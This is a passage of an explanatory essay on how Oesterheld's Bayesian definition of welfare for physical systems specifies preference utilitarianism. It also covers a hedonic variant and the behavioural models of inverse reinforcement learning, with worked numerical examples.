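# Specifying preference utilitarianism through probabilistic inference about what people want

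## What preference utilitarianism leaves unspecified

Utilitarianism is a family of moral theories on which the right action is the one with the best consequences for everyone it affects, with each individual's gains and losses added together. The theories differ over what counts as a gain. Classical utilitarians count happiness minus suffering, as Singer describes the view in *Practical Ethics*. Preference utilitarians count the satisfaction of preferences, so for them the best outcome is the one that satisfies all individuals' preferences most in total.

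That definition does not specify which things in the world have preferences, how to find out what those preferences are, or how to add one individual's preferences to another's. The theory's advocates had taken much of this for granted. Oesterheld (2018), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, proposes to fill these gaps with probability theory. He treats a person, or any other physical object, as evidence about the goal it serves, and weights each possible goal by its probability given that evidence.

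### Preferences in place of pleasure

Heathwood (2014), in *Subjective theories of well-being*, splits classical utilitarianism into three claims: we ought to make the world as good as we can; the world gets better just when the creatures in it become better off; and a creature becomes better off just when its balance of pleasure over pain improves. Preference utilitarians keep the first two claims and replace the third. Their replacement need not involve feelings. On the definition Zinke uses in *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, the world satisfies a person's preference that p if and only if p is true, even if the person never learns that it is. If Cheops wanted a grand funeral, then a grand funeral satisfied his preference, even though he was dead.

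Hedonistic and preference utilitarianism agree most of the time, because people mostly want what they expect to enjoy. In *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism*, an essay on the Center on Long-Term Risk's site, Brian Tomasik puts the overlap at roughly 90% for his own selfish preferences. His exceptions include people who would refuse to enter a machine that feeds them blissful experiences, and a monk who fasts for two weeks in pursuit of a higher calling. The economist Harsanyi argues from such exceptions in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*. He points out that people want real success and real love from others, and would not settle for even a perfect illusion of them. He adds that parents who make sacrifices for their children mainly want the children to be happy, and that their own happiness is a by-product.

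The three main proponents of preference utilitarianism are John Harsanyi and the philosophers R. M. Hare and Peter Singer, who was Hare's student. *Utilitarianism and beyond* (Sen and Williams, 1982) reprints essays by Hare and Harsanyi, who reach similar conclusions from very different starting points.

Hare starts from the word "ought". Someone who says that a debtor ought to go to prison is prescribing for every situation of that kind, including any in which he is the debtor. To prescribe sincerely, he has to imagine himself in each person's position in turn, with that person's desires instead of his own. Baron writes in *Richard Hare* that this turns a conflict between several people's preferences into a conflict within one thinker, who has to weigh them all as if they were his. Hare concluded that the thinker will choose whatever satisfies those preferences most. Many readers doubted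 that the logic of a word could produce such a specific morality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* records that the argument met with almost as much scepticism as attention.

Harsanyi derives a utilitarian formula from axioms about rational preference. He also holds that the final test of what is good for someone can only be that person's own wants, a principle he calls preference autonomy. His formula ranks societies by average utility, whereas others use the total. The two rankings are the same for a fixed population.

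Singer made preference utilitarianism famous by applying it, and later gave it up. McMahan (2025) writes in *Are animals – and persons – morally "replaceable"?* that Singer held Hare's version through three editions of *Practical Ethics*. In the interview *Twenty Questions*, Singer says that his co-author Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek persuaded him to adopt hedonistic utilitarianism, partly through her reply to the experience machine argument. So the choice between the two theories is still unsettled among utilitarians.

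Advocates of preference utilitarianism disagree about which preferences to count. Harsanyi counts informed preferences, the ones a person would have with all the relevant facts and full use of them. In his example, Ron has pneumonia and asks for a drug that doesn't treat it, but his informed preference is for the drug that does. Harsanyi also excludes preferences based on sadism, envy or malice, even if they are informed. Hare counts even a sadist's desires and relies on the victim's suffering to outweigh them. He left unfinished the question of how to treat desires about parts of other people's lives that don't affect one's own.

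### From an ordering to a number

In economics, a preference is an ordering of outcomes. Zinke gives the example of an engaged couple, Ann and Ben, who can afford only one honeymoon. Ann prefers the mountains to the sea. Suppose she also prefers the sea to staying at home. The numbers 3, 2, 1 represent her ordering, and so do 100, 2, 1. These numbers are ordinal, which means that only their order matters, so we can't tell from them whether Ann slightly favours the mountains or longs for them.

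A cardinal utility function u assigns each outcome a number, and the sizes of the gaps between the numbers are meaningful, as well as their order. The usual way to obtain one, due to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, uses choices between gambles. Suppose Ann can choose either the sea for certain or a lottery that sends her to the mountains with probability p and otherwise leaves her at home, and she is indifferent when p is 0.7. If we set u(home) = 0 and u(mountains) = 1, then u(sea) = 0.7, because that is the lottery's expected utility, the average of its outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities.

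Harsanyi gives the example of a man who pays $5 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of $1,000. The prize is only 200 times the stake, but the man must care about winning it at least 1,000 times as much as he minds losing the stake, or he would not buy the ticket. Perhaps he badly needs a deposit for a car. Critics including John Rawls have objected that this measures a taste for gambling, which has no moral weight. Harsanyi answers that people take large risks for what they want badly. Someone who risks his life to escape a regime that bars him from university has given good evidence of how much he wants to study. This reply seems right, but it concerns how strongly one person wants one thing compared with another, not how strongly he wants it compared with how strongly somebody else does.

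That limit comes from the arithmetic of expected value. We assigned 0 to Ann's worst outcome and 1 to her best, but any two numbers would do if the best outcome got the larger one. For any positive number a and any constant b, the expected value of a × u + b is a times the expected value of u, plus b. So u, 2u and u + 5 rank every outcome and every gamble identically, and we couldn't tell from any choice Ann made which of them is "really" hers.

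This makes no difference as long as Ann is alone. But suppose Ben joins her, and his utilities are 1 for the sea and 0.8 for the mountains. Adding his utilities to Ann's gives 1 + 0.8 = 1.8 for the mountains and 0.7 + 1 = 1.7 for the sea, so the couple should go to the mountains. If we double Ben's numbers, his preferences stay the same, but the totals become 2.6 for the mountains and 2.7 for the sea, so the couple should go to the sea. Adding 5 to Ben's numbers would not change the verdict, since it raises both totals equally, but it would matter if we were comparing a world that contains Ben with one that does not. Oesterheld acknowledges that moving from orderings to utility functions does not solve the problem of comparing people, though he writes that it does bring the problem into the open.

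### Guessing a want from an act

So far we have taken Ann's and Ben's preferences as given. In practice we have to infer them, and Bayes' theorem is the rule for doing so under uncertainty.

Suppose that a dinner guest gets up and goes to the kitchen. Before seeing any more, the host thinks there is a 50% chance that the guest wants water, 30% that he wants something to eat and 20% that he wants a quiet place to make a call. These are prior probabilities. Then the guest takes a glass from the cupboard. Thirsty guests do that often, say with probability 0.8; hungry ones seldom, 0.1; callers hardly ever, 0.05. These are the likelihoods. Multiply each prior by its likelihood and the results are 0.40, 0.03 and 0.01, which add up to 0.44. Divide each by that total, and the posterior probability that the guest wants water is 0.40 / 0.44, about 91%. In symbols, with u for the want:

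P(u | act) = P(act | u) × P(u) / P(act)

where P(act), here 0.44, is the sum of the products over all the wants considered.

Under this rule, an act that is equally likely whatever the guest wants doesn't change the probabilities. A want can also fit the evidence perfectly and still be a bad guess. If the guest's only wish in life were to move that glass at that exact minute, the likelihood would be 1, higher than for thirst. But if the host gives so odd a wish a prior of one in a million, its probability stays negligible.

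Computer scientists make the same kind of inference about agents that act over many steps, and call it inverse reinforcement learning. It works back from the way an agent acts to the reward function the agent pursues. A reward function, R, is a utility function broken into scores for single states or actions, which are added up over time. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner might earn a point for each clean tile and lose ten for hitting the cat. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from the reward function and looks for a policy, a full description of what the agent does in every situation, that earns a lot of reward.

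### Agents outside the world

Sen and Williams complain that utilitarians view people the way an analyst of national petrol consumption views petrol tanks, with no interest in them beyond the quantity each contains. Whether or not the complaint is fair, the theory needs only a list of individuals and a number for each of them in each outcome.

The standard formulas take the agents and their utility functions as given. Oesterheld writes Harsanyi's formula as the sum of the utility functions U_n over all agents n in a set N, and also gives a variant from the machine ethics literature that weights each agent by w_n. He traces the habit of taking these inputs as given to game theory, which normally separates an agent from its environment, with actions passing one way and observations the other. The players are outside the game and do not choose their goals. He calls this a dualism of consciousness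 and matter. In the world as physicists describe it, brains obey the same laws as everything else, and preferences result from processes in bodies, so a blow to the head can change them. That description doesn't include a list of agents or their utility functions, which leaves open which objects count and what utility function a given object has.

An economist could fairly reply that this is not a defect in a formula meant for tax policy, where everyone knows who the taxpayers are. Harsanyi also did more than assume the list. He argued that we attribute feelings to other people only by supposing that beings who resemble us outwardly also resemble us inwardly, and he admitted that no observation can test this. The supposition works well enough for humans, but it becomes less helpful the less a being resembles us.

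McMahan explains that, on pure preference utilitarianism, a being with no conception of itself as having a future cannot want to go on living, so killing it painlessly frustrates no such want. Whether a fish has any preference about tomorrow therefore determines whether a preference utilitarian has this reason to spare it. Singer found he had to add a second kind of value, independent of preferences, to explain what is bad about painlessly killing beings that lack this want. One could try to draw the boundary with another notion, such as life, personhood or self-consciousness, but Oesterheld doubts that anyone can define these sharply for physical systems in general.

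Oesterheld illustrates the difficulty with a cellular automaton, a toy universe made of cells that change by a fixed rule. The best-known is the Game of Life, played on an endless grid of squares, each on or off. At every tick, a square that is on stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and a square that is off comes on if exactly three are. All other squares are off at the next tick. This rule produces patterns that travel, collide and build other patterns. Oesterheld shows one state of such a world, adapted from a picture of a "breeder", a pattern that moves across the grid and leaves a trail of "guns" that fire off small travelling shapes without end.

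The full description of the breeder's world is a list of cells and their values, with no cell labelled as part of an agent. A viewer might say that the breeder is trying to fill the plane, but the description doesn't settle whether the breeder is one individual, every gun is, or there are no individuals at all. Oesterheld calls each candidate a structure, meaning any finite set of cells together with their values, connected or not. A patch of ten cells by ten contains more than 10^30 structures.

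The puzzle also arises for familiar scenes. People can easily find the cat in a photograph of a kitchen, but they cannot write down how they do it, and a definition has to. A list of the particles in the kitchen would be no easier to read than the grid. Oesterheld needs only a world that is simple enough to define things in and where familiar intuitions cannot fill gaps in a definition unnoticed, so the argument does not require our universe to be a cellular automaton.

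A definition that reads preferences off the physical facts by inference, and then adds them up, needs five parts:

- A likelihood, the probability that something serving the utility function u would act, or be built, as this thing is. The host had it from experience with thirsty and hungry people. For a pattern of cells there is no such experience to draw on.
- A prior over utility functions, without which a goal made to measure for the evidence, like the wish about the glass, would beat every sensible one.
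- A set of individuals, the N that the standard formulas start from.
- A common scale, because Ben's behaviour is the same under u and 2u and the honeymoon depends on which of them goes into the total.
- A sum, or an average if Harsanyi is right, taken over everyone who ever exists. In a world that goes on forever the running total may never settle on a value.

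## A Bayesian definition of welfare for physical systems

*Synthese* published Oesterheld's definition online in September 2015 and in print in 2016. He specifies some of the five parts in much more detail than others. He includes every structure in the set of individuals and writes out the sum in full. He describes what the likelihood and the prior ought to express but gives no formulas for them. He sets aside the common scale, hoping that finding everyone's utility function by the same procedure is fair enough.

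### Cells, structures and histories

A cellular system, in his notation, is a triple (C, S, d). C is a countable set of cells, S is a finite set of values that a cell can take, and d is a rule that turns any state of the whole world into the next one. In the Game of Life, C is the endless grid, S contains only "on" and "off", and d is the rule about two or three neighbours. The general definition does not require the cells to lie on a grid, and it allows a cell's next value to depend on cells far away.

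Each structure str occupies a finite set of cells, which Oesterheld calls a space. These cells are part of the structure's definition, so two identical guns in different corners of the grid are different structures. A history h gives the state of the world at every time step, starting from h(0), with h(n) = d(h(n − 1)). The rule d is deterministic, so the starting state fixes all later states. Oesterheld chose deterministic rules to keep the formalism simple, and he expects the definition to carry over to worlds with chance.

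The evidence is str@i, the event that str exists at time step i. It has to include the time step because a utility function assigns a number to a whole history. Suppose the same pattern appears on the same cells at steps 10 and 5,000. If the evidence were the pattern alone, both occurrences would have the same utility function, applied to the same history, so the earlier one couldn't care about its own fate without caring just as much about the later one's. Including the time step lets the two occurrences have different goals.

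One could instead give both the same utility function and apply it only to the history from each one's own time onwards. Oesterheld is wary of this because it ignores the possibility that the past depends on present choices. He cites Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. A very reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box if it foresaw that you would take only that box, and nothing if it foresaw that you would also take the thousand dollars beside it. The predictor has already acted when you choose, yet people who take only the closed box nearly always get the million.

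### The goal of a hypothetical chooser

To find out what a very odd organism wants, we might put it into different environments and see what it does to them. We might also ask it, or work out its behaviour from its insides. If some quantity goes up wherever the organism is, perhaps the organism wants it to go up. But some quantities go up anyway, and some goals are too contrived to believe in. Oesterheld uses Bayes' theorem to take account of both doubts:

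P(u | str@i) = P(str@i | u) × P(u) / P(str@i)

A thirsty guest is likely to take a glass because thirst produces that kind of act. In the likelihood on the right, the evidence is the structure itself rather than an act, so we need something that could have produced the structure. Oesterheld therefore equates "u is the goal of str" with "maximising u was the goal of an entity that chose str". P(str@i | u) is then the probability that an approximately rational chooser, free to fill that space at step i and wanting to maximise u, would fill it with str. For a given u, these probabilities add up to 1 over all the structures that could occupy the space.

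The chooser is hypothetical. It is a device for scoring how well a structure suits a goal, and it comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Dennett's *True Believers* (1981) describes a way of predicting behaviour that he calls the intentional stance. You treat an object as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want, and predict that it will act on those beliefs and wants. For instance, you can expect a chess computer to leave your knight alone because it would lose a rook by taking it. Oesterheld describes his own method as reversing this stance, because he starts from the object and infers the goal.

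Treating a thing's goal as its purpose also has a precedent in Dennett's *Evolution, Error and Intentionality* (1988), which describes a drinks machine with a detector built to accept American quarters. Someone ships it to Panama, where the quarter-balboa has the same weight, size and metal. If the local Pepsi-Cola franchise-holder picks the machine because it accepts quarter-balboas, detecting those coins becomes its purpose and accepting an American quarter becomes a mistake, although nothing inside the machine has changed. Dennett argues that human purposes have the same standing, with natural selection as the chooser. Selection favoured hearts for pumping blood, not for their rhythm, without representing any reasons, so on this view a chooser doesn't have to be a mind.

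However, the equation can attribute a designer's goals to the thing designed. Dennett mentions the laying hen as something whose purpose we know because its breeders have told us. Somebody who wanted people to have eggs would do well to choose a hen, so a hen has a high likelihood under the goal "people have eggs". By the definition, that goal is then partly the hen's own, and the hen's welfare increases when the farmer has eggs for breakfast. A hen is also a good choice for somebody whose goal is the hen's safety, but the formula gives that goal no extra weight for being the hen's. People have a similar problem if natural selection did the choosing, since, as Dennett points out, our interests and those of our genes may well diverge.

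### From posteriors to welfare

The welfare of a structure is the utility of the history under each possible goal, weighted by the posterior probability of that goal:

U(str@i) = Σ_u P(u | str@i) × u(h)

Each structure is assumed to have exactly one goal, so the posterior probabilities of its possible goals add up to 1. Oesterheld considered an alternative modelled on medical diagnosis, in which a structure could have several goals or none, just as a patient can have several diseases or none. Each goal would then have its own probability, and these would not need to add up to 1. He kept the single-goal assumption and represented a structure that wants nothing by a constant utility function, which gives every history the same number.

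In this invented example, only four structures, A, B, C and D, can occupy a certain space, and there are three candidate goals. The constant function u0 has a prior of 0.5, u1 has 0.3 and u2 has 0.2. A chooser with goal u0 is indifferent and picks each structure with probability 0.25. A chooser with goal u1 picks A with probability 0.7 and each of the others with probability 0.1. A chooser with goal u2 picks B with probability 0.7 and each of the others with probability 0.1.

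For A, the products of prior and likelihood are 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125, 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 and 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. They add up to 0.355, and dividing each by that total gives the posteriors in the first row.

| Structure | u0 (indifferent) | u1 | u2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.352 | 0.592 | 0.056 |
| B | 0.424 | 0.102 | 0.475 |
| C or D | 0.714 | 0.171 | 0.114 |

Now take a history h1 that satisfies u1 but not u2, and a history h2 that satisfies u2 but not u1. Let a satisfied goal score 1 and an unsatisfied one 0, and let u0 be 0 throughout. A's welfare is 0.352 × 0 + 0.592 × 1 + 0.056 × 0 = 0.592 in h1 and 0.056 in h2. B's welfare is 0.102 in h1 and 0.475 in h2. If each history contains one A and one B, and we ignore everything else in them, the totals are about 0.69 for h1 and 0.53 for h2, so h1 is better. With a second B in each history, the totals are 0.79 for h1 and 1.01 for h2, so h2 is better.

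C fits u1 and u2 equally well, since both choosers pick it with probability 0.1. Its welfare is still higher in h1 (0.171) than in h2 (0.114), entirely because the priors favour u1. The difference is small, but seven structures like C would outweigh one B.

Setting u0 to 0 also matters when the histories being compared contain different structures. If u0 were 1 throughout, each C would add 0.714 to its history simply by wanting nothing, while each A would add only 0.352 in this way, so one could improve the world by replacing things that want something with things that don't. Oesterheld calls constant utility functions irrelevant for decisions, which is true if the histories contain the same structures, because the constant then adds the same amount to both totals.

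To get from one structure to the whole world, Oesterheld adds up the welfare of all structures at all times:

Σ_i Σ_str@i Σ_u P(u | str@i) × u(h)

The first sum runs over time steps, the second over every structure present in the state h(i), and the third over every utility function. Because the second sum covers every structure, nobody has to supply a list of agents. Applied to our world, the formula would include Ann, the left half of Ann's brain, and Ann together with her suitcase. Oesterheld relies on the meaningless combinations having nearly all their posterior weight on constant utility functions. A person is a series of structures, at least one for every time step of her life, and the utility functions assigned to each structure apply to the whole history. Cheops's wish for a grand funeral therefore counts toward the total at the time steps when he was alive.

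### Entropy and made-to-measure goals

Entropy, roughly the disorder of a system, increases around almost everything, including people, but we don't usually say that people want disorder. The formula is supposed to give the same result. If almost any structure would increase entropy equally well, a chooser with that goal has no reason to pick one over another, so the probability of it picking any particular structure is low. A goal that singles out the structure we observe will therefore score higher.

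This works only if there is such a goal. If we move 0.05 of the prior in the example from u0 to an entropy goal, each structure again has a likelihood of 0.25 under that goal. For A, the posterior of the entropy goal is 0.0125 / 0.355, or about 0.035, which is lower than its prior because u1 explains A better. For C, it is 0.0125 / 0.175, or about 0.071, which is higher than its prior. Wanting entropy and wanting nothing give every structure the same likelihood, so no structure is evidence for one over the other, and the ratio of their posteriors stays at the prior ratio of 1 to 9.

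Goals tailored to a system's observed behaviour have the opposite problem, because they fit the evidence too well. Dennett gives the example of a lectern that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. A rational agent with those beliefs and desires would stay put, as the lectern does. Dennett rejects this interpretation because we chose the desires to match what we had already seen the lectern do, so it predicts nothing we didn't already know.

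In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) prove that this trick always works for deterministic systems. They describe a system by its policy and interpret it as trying to make some success event happen at least once, in an environment that it may be wrong about. For any deterministic policy, there is a goal and an imagined environment for which that policy is the only optimal one, because you can always suppose that any deviation from it would make success impossible. They call this "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" for anyone who hopes to recognise agents by some special feature of their behaviour.

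The prior in Oesterheld's formula has to make such goals improbable, as it did with the odd wish about the glass. With only four structures, a prior of one in a million is low enough, since the goal of getting exactly D then has a posterior of about 0.000006. But a patch of ten cells by ten has 2^100 patterns, about 10^30, and an indifferent chooser would pick any given one with a probability of about 10^−30. With a prior of one in a million, a goal tailored to the actual pattern would beat indifference by more than 10^24 to one. So the prior of these goals has to shrink as the structures get larger. Oesterheld suggests a prior that penalises goals with long descriptions, which at least helps, since an exact specification of a large pattern is usually long.

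If that penalty were too weak, nearly all the weight would go to goals tailored to individual structures, and every history would come out about equally good. A structure satisfies its tailored goal just by existing, and every history has exactly one structure on each space at each step.

### What the posterior measures

Oesterheld interprets his posterior as the degree to which a utility function is important to a structure, so A has goal u1 to the degree 0.592. The dinner host's 91%, by contrast, described his uncertainty about a fact, whether the guest was thirsty, which he could have learned by asking. In a purely physical world, Oesterheld writes, the structure is all there is, so it has no "true intentions" for us to be ignorant of. He calls the weighted sum of utilities "expected utility", but warns that there is no actual utility for it to approximate.

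The two readings lead to the same ranking of histories but different advice. Suppose a doctor assigns a 60% probability to her patient wanting an operation and 40% to him wanting to be left alone. If the probabilities reflect her uncertainty about what he wants, she should find out more before acting. But if he has both goals to those degrees, there is nothing more to find out, and she should act on the compromise between them.

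Like Oesterheld, Dennett denies that there is a hidden fact. He holds that when two interpretations of a thing's function are both well supported, no deeper fact decides between them. The essay *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* likewise argues that when we say an agent has preferences, we are choosing an interpretation. According to the essay, the preferences feel like a fact about the world because humans instinctively interpret each other in much the same way. A related proposal about consciousness, on the site Reducing Suffering, would weigh rival interpretations of a physical system by how simple, reliable and robust they are.

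Many philosophers reject the premise. Dennett names Jerry Fodor, John Searle, Fred Dretske and Saul Kripke among those who think there is always a fact about what a person's mental state really means, whether or not an interpreter could discover it. If they are right, the posterior is, at least for people, a guess about that fact and may be a bad one.

Even if there is no hidden fact, the probabilities need not be shares of anything. Dennett thinks that how well an interpretation predicts is an objective matter. In his example, Martians who could calculate the path of every particle on Wall Street would still miss a real pattern if they didn't see that indefinitely many different finger movements would place the same order for 500 shares. But when two interpretations predict equally well, he says only that there is no fact about which is correct. Oesterheld's formula would give each of them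 half the weight if their priors were equal. Bayes' theorem doesn't justify using the probabilities as moral weights, because it is a rule for dividing belief among hypotheses of which one is true, and here the hypotheses concern a chooser who everyone agrees is imaginary. Using them this way is a further ethical choice. It may be a reasonable one, since it is hard to think of another weight that takes account of both fit and plausibility.

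A closely related method shows how much the result depends on who does the calculating. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) computes the probability that a system is an agent, which pursues a goal, rather than a device, which only reacts to its inputs. It tests the method on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The agent hypothesis is that the triangle heads for one of the balloons, with occasional slips, and the device hypothesis is that it picks each move based on what is in front of it and what it did last. The two hypotheses start at even odds. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the method classified it as a device with near certainty, and when it went straight to the magenta balloon, the method classified it as an agent. After 100 random moves, the probability that it was a device was 92%.

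Orseau and colleagues describe these numbers as subjective probabilities, which depend on the observer's biases and background knowledge. That is harmless if we only want to predict a triangle's behavior. If the numbers are shares of welfare, two observers with different priors will disagree about how much a thing's goals matter, even if neither has made a mistake. Oesterheld accepts that his priors are "ultimately subjective". He could ask everyone to use the same prior, but choosing that prior would also be a moral decision.

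The comparison also shows a gap in Oesterheld's list of hypotheses, which contains nothing like a device. Every structure has to be the choice of an agent that either wants something or is indifferent. In the obvious version of indifference, all patterns are equally likely, so an indifferent agent mostly produces noise. A salt crystal is extremely regular, so indifference explains it badly, and a simple goal that calls for regular patterns explains it well. Unless the likelihood under u0, the indifferent utility function, allows for regularity without a goal, the definition will attribute a preference to the crystal.

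The posterior also doesn't measure how strongly a structure wants something. In an essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Tomasik describes Dorothy, whose only goal is to prevent the construction of domino towers, and Chris, whose ethical belief conflicts with hers. He argues that if Dorothy holds her belief twice as strongly, it in some sense "exists" twice as much and deserves twice the consideration. Oesterheld's similar-looking weights have a different source. A has more of u1 than B has of u2 because u1 started with a higher prior; the two structures suit their goals equally well. A structure that is badly suited to achieving its goal gets a low likelihood however much it cares. For example, a paralysed patient who longs to recover may be a poor choice of structure for anyone who wants to bring that recovery about. One could count what she would do if she could move, much like the suggestion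 to infer behaviour from an organism's internals, but the likelihood would have to include this explicitly.

### A hedonic variant

On the preference formula, Cheops is better off for a funeral he never saw. In 2018, Oesterheld, in *Towards a Formalization of Hedonic Well-being in Physicalist World Models*, changed one term to get a version in which only what the individual believes can make it better or worse off. The underlying view is attitudinal hedonism, on which to be happy is to believe that you are getting what you want. For an agent a at step i:

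H(a@i) = Σ_u P(u | a@i) × E[u(h) | a]

The definition replaces the actual utility u(h) with E[u(h) | a], the expected utility given only that a exists in exactly its present physical state. The idea is that a brain usually comes to be in the state of believing something by learning that it is true. If brains in that state mostly occur in histories where the thing is true, the brain encodes the belief, even in the rare history where the belief is false. The expectation omits the time step because the agent may not know what time it is.

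Anna's main goal in life is to preserve the environment. She has read books and statistics about it, visited the Arctic and talked to experts. Someone who could read her brain perfectly could estimate the state of the environment from the traces these experiences left in her memory. If they would estimate that it is in a bad state, the formula counts Anna as unhappy, whatever the environment is really like. Similarly, in the invented example, suppose that structure A's physical state gives h1 a probability of 20% and h2 a probability of 80%. A's hedonic welfare is then 0.592 × 0.2 + 0.056 × 0.8, or about 0.16, in both histories, whereas its preference welfare was 0.592 in h1 and 0.056 in h2.

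Oesterheld raises the main objection himself: people don't know everything that one could infer from their bodies. An unnoticed tumour is part of Anna's physical state, so the formula would lower her happiness before she knew about it. People also draw the wrong conclusions from what they do know. In his example, Bob knows the accident rate in his region and how much he drives, which together imply a 0.01% chance of dying in a crash in the next year. Like most people, he neglects such base rates and thinks he drives better than average, so he puts the chance at 0.0001%, and the formula underestimates his happiness.

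A possible remedy is to consider only the algorithm that a brain carries out and ignore its other physical details, but it is hard to say which algorithm a physical system is carrying out. The formula also treats old and new beliefs alike, although learning that you have won the lottery makes you much happier than having known it for years. Oesterheld considers counting only recent changes in belief, but comparing a person's earlier and later beliefs requires defining what makes them the same person's. He also considers giving more weight to whatever the agent is currently thinking about. Unlike the original, the variant also needs a probability distribution over histories, because the expectation is undefined without one.

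### What the definition still lacks

Nobody can compute the original formula either, even for a simulated cellular automaton, because it sums over every structure, time step and utility function, and the simplicity prior that Oesterheld suggests is itself incomputable. Orseau and colleagues could finish their calculation because they allowed only four goals. In the real world, one would also need to know the state of every particle and translate the definition from cells into the actual laws of physics.

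Oesterheld points out that this makes the definition hard to judge as well as hard to use. People usually test an ethical theory by working out what it recommends and asking whether that is acceptable. No one can work out what this definition recommends, so the totals might depend mostly on trivial systems without anybody noticing. He presents the definition as a first step, which later work may revise or discard.

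He also leaves both distributions open, and thinks that specifying the likelihood may require resolving a long dispute about rational choice. Causal decision theorists evaluate an option by what it would bring about, while evidential decision theorists evaluate it by what one could expect on learning that someone had taken it. The two approaches nearly always agree about an ordinary purchase. But the imaginary chooser has to put a different structure into a deterministic world at step i. Either the past stays as it was and the rule d fails for one step, or the rule always holds and the past was different. These two assumptions lead to different histories, and so to different answers about which structure serves u best.

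## Models of how wants produce behaviour

The dinner host could infer thirst from a guest taking a glass because he knew how often thirsty guests take one. Any inference from acts to wants needs such likelihoods. In inverse reinforcement learning, they come from a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how a reward function produces behaviour. Oesterheld also needs such an assumption for the hypothetical chooser who fills a space with a structure, but he requires only that the chooser be approximately rational. A more exact assumption would most naturally come from the models that computer scientists have built for ordinary agents.

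### Perfect and noisy choice

The simplest assumption is that people always do what is best by their own lights. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which reward functions make a given policy optimal. Their setting is a Markov decision process: a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 two steps away is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.1 now. Write Q*(s, a) for the total discounted reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts optimally from then on. A policy π is optimal if, in every state s,

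Q*(s, π(s)) ≥ Q*(s, a) for every action a

The input is the agent's whole policy and a full description of the environment, and the output is a set of reward functions. That set always includes the function that is 0 everywhere, since every policy is optimal when all rewards are 0.

Real people also often break the condition. Suppose someone chooses between tea and coffee on four mornings and picks tea three times. We know that her utility for tea is either 1 higher than for coffee or 1 lower, and we think the two equally likely. A perfect optimiser with either preference would have picked the same drink every morning, so both hypotheses have a likelihood of 0 and Bayes' theorem gives no answer.

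The usual remedy is to assume that she is Boltzmann-rational, meaning that better options are likelier but not certain:

P(a) = exp(β × u(a)) / Σ_b exp(β × u(b))

The sum runs over all the options b, and β measures how consistent she is. At β = 0 she picks at random, and as β grows she gets closer to always picking the option she most prefers. At β = 1, a tea lover picks tea with probability 0.73 and coffee with probability 0.27, so any particular sequence of three teas and one coffee has a likelihood of 0.73³ × 0.27, or about 0.105. For a coffee lover, the likelihood is 0.27³ × 0.73, or about 0.014. The posterior probability that she prefers tea is therefore 0.105 / (0.105 + 0.014) = 0.88. At β = 2, the same four mornings give a posterior probability of 0.98.

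The rise comes entirely from assuming that she is more consistent. If she seldom slips, three teas are strong evidence that she prefers tea, and the coffee was a rare accident. If we don't know β and think 1 and 2 equally likely, the posterior for tea is 0.92, and the record slightly favours β = 1 (59%), because a person with β = 2 would usually choose her preferred drink all four times. The formula contains only the product of β and u, so somebody who cares twice as much about her drink but is half as consistent has exactly the same choice probabilities.

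Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied this rule to sequences of actions by putting Q* in the place of utility. Their method takes a list of observed pairs, each a state and the action the agent took there, together with the transition probabilities, a prior over reward functions and a value for β. For each pair,

P(a | s, R) ∝ exp(β × Q*(s, a))

where ∝ means "is proportional to". Multiplying these terms over all the pairs gives the likelihood of the whole record. The multiplication is legitimate because of two further assumptions: that the agent is pursuing reward instead of exploring, and that its policy stays the same over time. An agent that learns as it goes, or that orders coffee because it had tea yesterday, violates the second unless the state includes yesterday's drink.

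The method returns a probability distribution over reward functions, which is easy to act on. Ramachandran and Amir prove that the optimal policy for the average reward function also has the smallest expected loss over the posterior. Oesterheld's welfare formula is a weighted sum, so it likewise treats each structure as if it had a single utility function, the posterior mean.

"Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning" tested its method on random environments with 10 to 1,000 states and two kinds of simulated agent. One had stopped learning just before it reached the optimal policy, and the other looked only a limited number of steps ahead. The method recovered rewards closer to the true ones than Ng and Russell's algorithm did. Neither agent chose by the Boltzmann rule, which the method assumes, so the method can tolerate some mistakes that the rule does not describe. But the mistakes were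 mild, and both agents were nearly optimal.

### Choosing a step or choosing a route

The likelihood also depends on what we take the options to be. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) gives the example of a driver with three equally good routes from A to B. At A the road forks into route 3 and a branch that later forks into routes 1 and 2. If the driver makes a Boltzmann choice at each fork, her first choice is 50–50, so she takes route 3 half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time. On the way back the forks come in a different order, so the percentages change, although she still likes all three routes equally.

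Ziebart and colleagues let whole paths compete with each other instead. They describe a path by its features, such as miles of motorway and number of left turns, and find a weight for each feature. With f for the path's feature totals and θ for the weights,

P(path) = exp(θ · f) / Z

where θ · f is the path's total reward and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The input is a set of complete paths, a map and a list of features. The formula is the least committal one, in the sense of having maximum entropy, among all those that reproduce the average feature totals in the data. Two paths with the same reward always get the same probability, so each of the three routes gets a third.

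The two models can lead us to infer different wants from the same behaviour. Suppose a driver takes route 3 on half her trips and each of the other two routes on a quarter. Under the step-by-step model, she is indifferent between the routes. Under the path model, the reward for route 3 must be higher than for either of the others by ln 2, about 0.69, because she takes it twice as often.

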